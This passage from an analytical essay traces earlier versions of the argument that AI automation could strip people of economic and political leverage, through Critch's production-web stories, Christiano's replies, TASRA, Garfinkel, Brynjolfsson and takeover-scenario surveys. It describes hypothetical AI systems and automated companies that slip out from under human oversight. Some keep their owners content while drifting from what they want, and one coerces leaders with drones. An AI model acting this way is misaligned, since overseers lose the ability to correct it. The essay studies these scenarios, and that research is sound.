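Courts can't help much either. Critch points out that American-style competition law judges companies largely by whether they harm consumers, and the production web's consumers get excellent products at very low prices.

None of the versions includes a government that stops serving its citizens because it no longer needs them. In version 1c, people ask officials to shut down the production web, and governments look for a way to do it. They give up because they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive. This dependence gives the companies leverage over the public.

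In the closest passage, countries with looser rules rapidly increase their exports and output, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or become less important. Critch doesn't mention taxes, and he says that citizens of the laxer countries receive more goods and services. A reader could still add that a government with so much income from automated companies would need its taxpayers less, as in the comparison with oil states.

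The political version is therefore absent from all four stories. They would unfold the same way if every government still relied on its people for revenue and soldiers, because governments would still be too slow, too afraid of losing business or too worried about a civil war. Critch's governments want to protect people but can't, whereas Drago and Laine describe governments that could do so but have little reason to.

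### Free cars and yachts

Version 1d suggests that governments still listen to their citizens. The organisation that builds free houses lowers house prices, which would normally anger existing homeowners, so many of them receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". These gifts make sense only if homeowners could persuade a government to interfere.

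The organisation therefore still has to pay for the homeowners' consent, although their work may be worth nothing to it. The project also hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, and later replaces them with robots and pays them off. It needs the carpenters' work for less than a year, but it needs the homeowners to stay quiet until its factories are too well defended for regulators to act against.

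A gift this generous can also make people's leverage look greater than it is. Suppose an organisation's automated factory can build a car for $500, and the organisation gives it to a homeowner who would have paid $30,000 for it. The homeowner feels very well treated, but the gift shows only that preventing the homeowner's opposition was worth $500 to the organisation. The same applies to the generous retirement packages in version 1a, if they are meant to prevent complaints.

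The organisations also use force. One of them arranges for every nuclear power to give up its nuclear weapons, using drones to threaten some of the leaders into complying, and the public celebrates. Leaders who have to be threatened evidently still have something the organisation wants, but threatening a few of them may be easier than bribing millions of voters.

### Whether a loyal company would still serve its owners

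In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano objected that automation and trade between machines don't explain why people do so badly. A company aligned with its shareholders would also automate completely, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible, then use the proceeds for whatever its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would try to secure them, just as it secured electricity for its factories. An aligned automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help avoiding it.

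Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times gives a number very far from 1. Small departures from what people want could compound similarly, for example along Alexander's chain of companies. The arithmetic applies only if nobody corrects the errors as they arise.

Critch then described how people could stop correcting automated companies. An automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they can't agree to do so,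 perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to work on cooperation between companies and between countries.

Christiano thought this described ordinary misalignment. If a system keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really want, he considers that a typical example of what alignment research should prevent.

They also disagreed about how much competition disadvantages companies that look after people. Critch thought that organisations with no aim except acquiring resources tend to outcompete those that also care about, say, people's relationships with their children. Christiano answered that the purely acquisitive organisations would win extremely slowly. He estimated that someone who reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99% would lose about half their share of the economy while the economy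 grew 10,000 times larger. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is only about 31%, which strengthens his point. His argument assumed that property rights remain secure, and he named war and the seizure of property as more serious dangers.

Carl Shulman added that the United States and China were powerful enough to stop companies from destroying humanity, and that honest AI advisers would warn the two countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He estimated a 10% or greater chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead to involuntary human extinction this century, and around a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. Shulman's argument applies better to extinction than to lost leverage, because a leader who wanted to stay alive would have reason to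 protect the oxygen supply but not necessarily anyone's wages or vote.

Christiano's objection is convincing about shareholders. Critch's explanation of why owners lose out depends on their companies becoming steadily less loyal to them, and better alignment would at least slow that down. But an aligned company might still do nothing for people who own no shares.

Neither of them pursued this. When Critch mentioned that many employees feel used by the institutions they work for, Christiano agreed that the economy serves managers and owners of capital better than the typical worker, but he didn't see what this had to do with the post. Its central claim, as he understood it, was that companies would fail their shareholders. He also said he couldn't tell what was happening with taxes in the story. Taxes and people without capital are central to *The Intelligence Curse*, so the 2021 discussion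 came close to its argument.

Christiano called Critch's post "similar in many ways" to his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. But the machines in Christiano's story keep seeking people's approval, while Critch's companies eventually no longer need it.

### Critch and Russell's restatement in 2023

Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the production web again in *TASRA* (2023). The paper sorts large-scale risks into six types, depending on who is responsible for the harm and whether they intended it. The production web illustrates the type in which no single group is responsible.

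Some details are new. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, goals their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question of why a company would aim to maximise production, because human executives sometimes pursue size and status at their shareholders' expense. Companies that insist on keeping human workers fail because they can't match their competitors' prices. The ending is also less certain. People might shut the web down, which would cause decades of hardship and possibly famine. They might instead end up at war with the companies, or die out before they could organise a defence.

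Critch and Russell then explain the story in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it. Competition leads companies to hand control to faster systems and to prefer trading with other automated companies. People can't agree on when to slow down. Once the web is self-contained, the companies have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", and they eventually become harmful.

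This is the clearest statement of the economic version in any of these texts. In it, companies stop protecting people because people have lost their roles as both workers and customers. The 2021 post used the word "appease", which left it unclear whether the companies had needed people's work, their purchases or only their permission.

Critch and Russell compare the automated companies to colonies that at first depended on a home country and later became independent enough to revolt. This fits the leverage argument well because a colony that still needed supplies from home would have to consider what the home country wanted. They also mention the oil industry, which people created and now find hard to regulate because oil companies interfere with the regulators. But the industry's power comes from money and political influence, and it still needs millions of workers and customers, so the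 comparison illustrates why governments fail to control companies better than it illustrates lost leverage.

A third comparison is with ants that feed on acacia trees. Some of them lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees. People who relied on AI for food and medicine might likewise be unable to give it up even if it began to harm them.

Governments again try to help and fail. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as strictly as food and drugs, and to make companies report how they use large amounts of computing power. They warn that if only a few places adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may simply run elsewhere. They also want at least one institution to monitor automated companies worldwide and check whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them.

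ARCHES had instead proposed keeping people, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant. That would preserve some of people's leverage over companies, whereas the 2023 proposals would rely on regulators to protect people. A regulator able to shut down the production web could protect people whom no company needed, but only while its government still had a reason to care about them. Neither ARCHES nor the production web stories address whether the government would still have such a reason.

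## Where the political argument appeared before 2025

The governments in Critch's stories want to protect people but can't. Before he published the stories, other writers had asked whether governments might stop wanting to protect people once they could manage without their citizens' work.

### Why the powerful accepted democracy

The historian Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, compared the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions with the support for Donald Trump and Brexit in 2016. The revolutionaries were vital to the economy but had no political power. Many Trump and Brexit supporters could vote but feared that they were losing their economic worth. Harari thought these voters might have the harder fight, because an elite that exploits people still needs them.

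Yuval Noah Harari made the political version of the leverage argument in his book *Homo Deus* (2016), nine years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. He warned that people could lose their economic and military usefulness, and that the political system would then stop attaching much value to them.

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* also argues that AI could make dictatorships more efficient. Democracies did well in the twentieth century partly because no central planner could process enough information to run a country, but AI may work best with all the data in one place. This argument doesn't depend on people losing leverage, because a dictator who still needed every worker would also benefit.

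Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, set out the political version of the argument at greater length in a February 2021 blog post, *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021). The post starts from how rare democracy has been. States appeared about five thousand years ago, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Other social trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in Europe.

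To explain the recent trend, he draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's work on industrialisation, which adds several reasons to their account of revolution and the vote. Only some of them involve elites needing people:

| What industrialisation changed | How this helped democracy | Does it depend on people being needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth moved from land to factories | Factories are hard to divide up and owners can build elsewhere, so elites feared voters less | No |
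| Industry gained from educated workers | Public schools benefited elites as well as voters | Yes |
| People moved to cities | Crowds could threaten the government more easily | No |
| Armies relied on mass conscription | Conscripts could resist serving until they got concessions | Yes |
| Supply chains became longer | Unrest did more economic damage | Partly |

Garfinkel admits that this theory leaves out a lot, including culture, and can't explain why India is a democracy and China isn't. He also mentions a rival theory by Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in which newly rich people support democracy to protect their wealth from the rulers. If this rival theory is right, ordinary people's leverage mattered less than the leverage argument assumes.

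### What full automation would change

Garfinkel then imagines an economy in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and automated forces could put down a revolt. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. A huge class of people might live on welfare, and they would have good reason to vote for drastic redistribution, particularly as nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working.

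In the strike example, this changes both amounts the ruler compares. Suppose 60 of the ruler's income depends on people, so a strike by half the workers costs 30 and the ruler concedes a demand for 25. If the workers instead ask for 40, the ruler refuses, even though people are as necessary as before. If the part that depends on people also falls to 20, the strike costs only 10, far less than the 40 they demand.

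He mentions two ways in which automation might help democracy instead. One is that elites in a much richer world might mind redistribution less. This works only if each doubling of a fortune brings less satisfaction than the one before. If every doubling brings the same satisfaction, losing half a fortune hurts a trillionaire as much as it hurts a millionaire.

The other is that machines could count votes and enforce the law so reliably that nobody could tamper with elections. Garfinkel points out that they could protect a dictatorship just as well.

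He first gave an 80% chance that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies, assuming that at least a million people still existed and largely governed themselves. He later lowered the figure to 65% and called it mostly made up. The estimate is little evidence for or against the leverage argument, because he based it mainly on how rare democracy has been in history.

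One reader objected that democracies become hard to overturn once they are established, because social norms, institutions and the role of the army change. Garfinkel doubted that these changes would sustain democracies for centuries after the conditions behind their rise had disappeared. They disagreed about the fourth link, whether institutions stop serving people once they no longer need to. Von Knebel (2026) also argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy arose from a unique set of conditions that may not last.

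### Knowledge as a source of bargaining power

People could lose bargaining power long before machines do everything. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people remain indispensable when AI augments them by helping them do things they never could before, but lose "economic and political bargaining power" when it automates what they already do. The trap in the title is that people without power have no way to improve their position.

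Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, traces much of this power to knowledge. Nobody can know everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so companies have had to rely on what many different employees know. Because an employer can't take that knowledge from an employee and give it to somebody else, the employee can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and sell it.

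*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) takes up his claim using John Nash's bargaining solution, which divides the gains from a deal to maximise the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. With equal bargaining power, each side gets what it could have had alone plus half of whatever the deal adds.

Suppose a company and its workers can produce *V* together, while the company could produce *c* alone and the workers *w*. The workers then get

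*w* + (*V* − *c* − *w*) / 2.

When *V* is 100 and *w* is 10, the workers get 45 if the company could produce only 20 without them. If software raises that output to 60, they get 25. At 90, they get 10, which is no more than they could earn by themselves, even though they may all still have jobs.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. The weaker party may therefore prefer to act while it still can. The paper is about bargaining between people and AI systems, but the same problem would arise between workers and the owners of those systems.

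Augmentation may not protect people as well as Brynjolfsson hopes. One of his examples is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop by combining people and machines instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the skills that machines now augment will stay useful for long. It also argues that the idea of a Turing trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. Such control would be an alternative to leverage at work, as long as people's votes still counted.

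### From the workplace to the state

Brynjolfsson says much less about governments than about companies. He argues that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, but he doesn't discuss whether rulers need soldiers, officials or obedient citizens. These are separate issues, because rich companies could capture a government that still relied on ordinary people for most of its revenue.

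His discussion of tax creates a difficulty for the political version of the argument. He compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit. One employs a thousand people, so the government collects income and payroll taxes as well as corporate tax. The other employs nobody and may pay only corporate tax. The government would seem to have a strong reason to favour the first company.

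American tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Congress needed workers' taxes but still rewarded companies for replacing workers. Lobbying or a belief that investment would benefit everyone might explain this. In either case, the state's need for people did not reliably lead it to protect their jobs.

Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but he warns that people who lived on payments would have little power to stop somebody from changing the arrangement and leaving them with next to nothing. He compares this to free trade, which economists supported on the understanding that governments would compensate the workers who lost out. The winners gained power and broke the bargain. The comparison supports his warning that promises to share wealth can be broken,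 although the workers who lost out still had some power, since their anger helped bring back tariffs.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) were more hopeful about compensation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, they argued that policy could counter AI's effects on inequality even if machines came to dominate human labour. Under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the people who would otherwise lose, using taxes that didn't distort the economy. This result concerns what a government could afford, and it assumes that the government would want to pay, whereas the political version of the argument is that it might not.

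Korinek and Stiglitz speculate about superhuman AI and how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny". Thomas Malthus thought populations would grow until most people could barely feed themselves. AI systems could multiply much faster than people, and competition from them might make basic necessities unaffordable. According to Kulveit and colleagues' summary, people might by then be too weak to preserve their property rights.

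Being too weak to defend property differs from not being needed. A small country may keep its land because it has good defences, even if its neighbours would gain by taking it. Serfs couldn't defend what they produced, even though their lords needed them. If people lost their property simply because AI systems overpowered them, it wouldn't matter whether a government still needed their labour.

The four works compare as follows:

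| Work | Links it states | Political version | What it treats as at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari | The first and third, leaving the others implied | Implicit here, explicit in *Homo Deus* | Democracy, liberty and equality |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | The third | At most implicit | Equality and, with superhuman AI, people's survival |
| Garfinkel | All four | Explicit | Democracy |
| Brynjolfsson | All four, mostly about companies | Explicit but brief | Equality and widely shared power |

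### How AI safety researchers sorted scenarios in 2021

Garfinkel's argument assumes that people still make the political decisions, and he says that a different analysis would apply if AI systems made them. Researchers who studied AI takeover started from the opposite assumption. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define a takeover as when AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition would not cover a dictator who no longer needed his subjects and whose machines obeyed him.

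Their post came out in September 2021, about six months after Garfinkel's essay. It compares seven scenarios, including both parts of Christiano's 2019 post, his 2021 story and the production web. Three variables are enough to tell them apart:

- **Speed:** whether AI capabilities jump suddenly.
- **Number of systems:** whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- **Alignment:** which unwanted goals the systems pursue, and how they came to have them.

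Clarke and Martin list six more variables, which cover how agentic and general the systems are, how similar they are to one another, how they interact, how strong competitive pressures are, and what makes the takeover irreversible. The nine variables don't include whether institutions still depend on people. Competitive pressure comes closest, but it explains why organisations adopt dangerous AI, which they might do while still needing most of their staff.

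They therefore think the production web differs from Christiano's stories mainly in how crude the machines' goals are. Unlike Christiano's systems, those trained to maximise output don't have to keep things looking good to people, so they become harmful as soon as nobody can stop them.

That explanation is compatible with the leverage argument, since companies with such goals would still have to look after people whose work they needed. But Clarke and Martin don't separate the two causes. When they summarize Critch's "flash economy", a faster version of the story, they mention that by the second year the AI systems have "little incentive" to preserve humanity's well-being. They treat this as a detail of the plot and don't ask which other scenarios depend on it.

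A survey from the previous year sorted scenarios in a similar way. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios they found most likely, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among possible causes. A breakdown in the comments under Clarke and Martin's post gives these averages, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

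| Cause of the catastrophe | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One superintelligent system takes over | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems, as in Christiano's Part II | 16% |
| Systems that pursue measurable goals, as in Part I | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The survey had no separate category for lost leverage. ARCHES had already described companies that no longer needed people, but a researcher worried about this in August 2020 would have had to choose "other" or the closest available option. At least a few of the "other" answers were variations on the first three scenarios. A researcher who feared that automation would end democracy would also have had to decide whether that counted as an existential catastrophe.

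The survey therefore can't show how seriously researchers took the leverage argument. Its categories also overlapped, and the post on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* advises readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

### How *Gradual Disempowerment* describes its predecessors

Kulveit and colleagues credit Christiano with the ideas that pursuing measurable goals could cause a slow catastrophe and that influence-seeking patterns could come to dominate AI systems. Elsewhere they cite him for the point that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. They don't credit him with the leverage argument, which doesn't appear in his stories. They describe him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but this is only partly right, because his second story ends in "sudden breakdowns", a phrase they quote themselves.

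"Gradual Disempowerment" gives Critch and his co-authors more credit. It says one of the risks in Critch and Russell's 2023 paper "matches ours" and quotes that paper's explanation of the production web. It takes only a general warning from ARCHES, about the side effects of many AI systems interacting. ARCHES also has a passage much closer to the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment", on companies over which humanity has lost its trade leverage. "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't mention it, even though Krueger is a co-author of both papers.

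They also quote a 2024 forecast by Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, on top of the risk from other causes. He placed four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The 50% is far higher than his 2021 estimate for extinction through competition between cultures. The two questions differ, but he had evidently become much more worried. The 2024 forecast supports the economic version of the argument because the danger, as in the production web, comes from industries that can sustain themselves without people.

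Kulveit and colleagues take from economists the claim that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace people at nearly every kind of thinking, leaving them no more sophisticated work to move into. They also cite Korinek and Stiglitz as an example of the existing debate about power becoming concentrated in a few human hands. To that debate they add the possibility that power passes to AI systems and no humans keep it.

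*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is another predecessor, closer to the gradual part of the argument. It contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it crosses a critical threshold. This could happen whether or not institutions still needed people. For example, damage to infrastructure and public trust might accumulate in a country where everyone had a job.

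In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues say they generalise earlier arguments about how AI may affect particular systems in isolation. They name Korinek and Stiglitz as a source for the economy and *Machine Culture*, a 2023 article by Levin Brinkmann and others, for culture, but they name no equivalent source for the state.

The section on states in "Gradual Disempowerment" cites Tilly, Levi and the literature on rentier states to show that governments have depended on their citizens, and other works on what AI could do for surveillance and policing. But it cites no earlier source for its argument that a government that relied on AI instead of its citizens would have less reason to look after them.

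Their reference list leaves out Harari's essay, Garfinkel's essay, *The Turing Trap*, and Acemoglu and Robinson's work on why elites gave up power. They do cite a 2017 book by Andrew McAfee and Brynjolfsson, but for a point about companies adopting AI to stay competitive.

Garfinkel's essay is the most important omission because it contains the full political version of the argument. He had also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people interested in AI risk were likely to see it. The argument about states had therefore been public for almost four years when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Kulveit and his co-authors may have reached it independently, since anyone who applied standard theories of democracy to full automation could come to the same conclusion.
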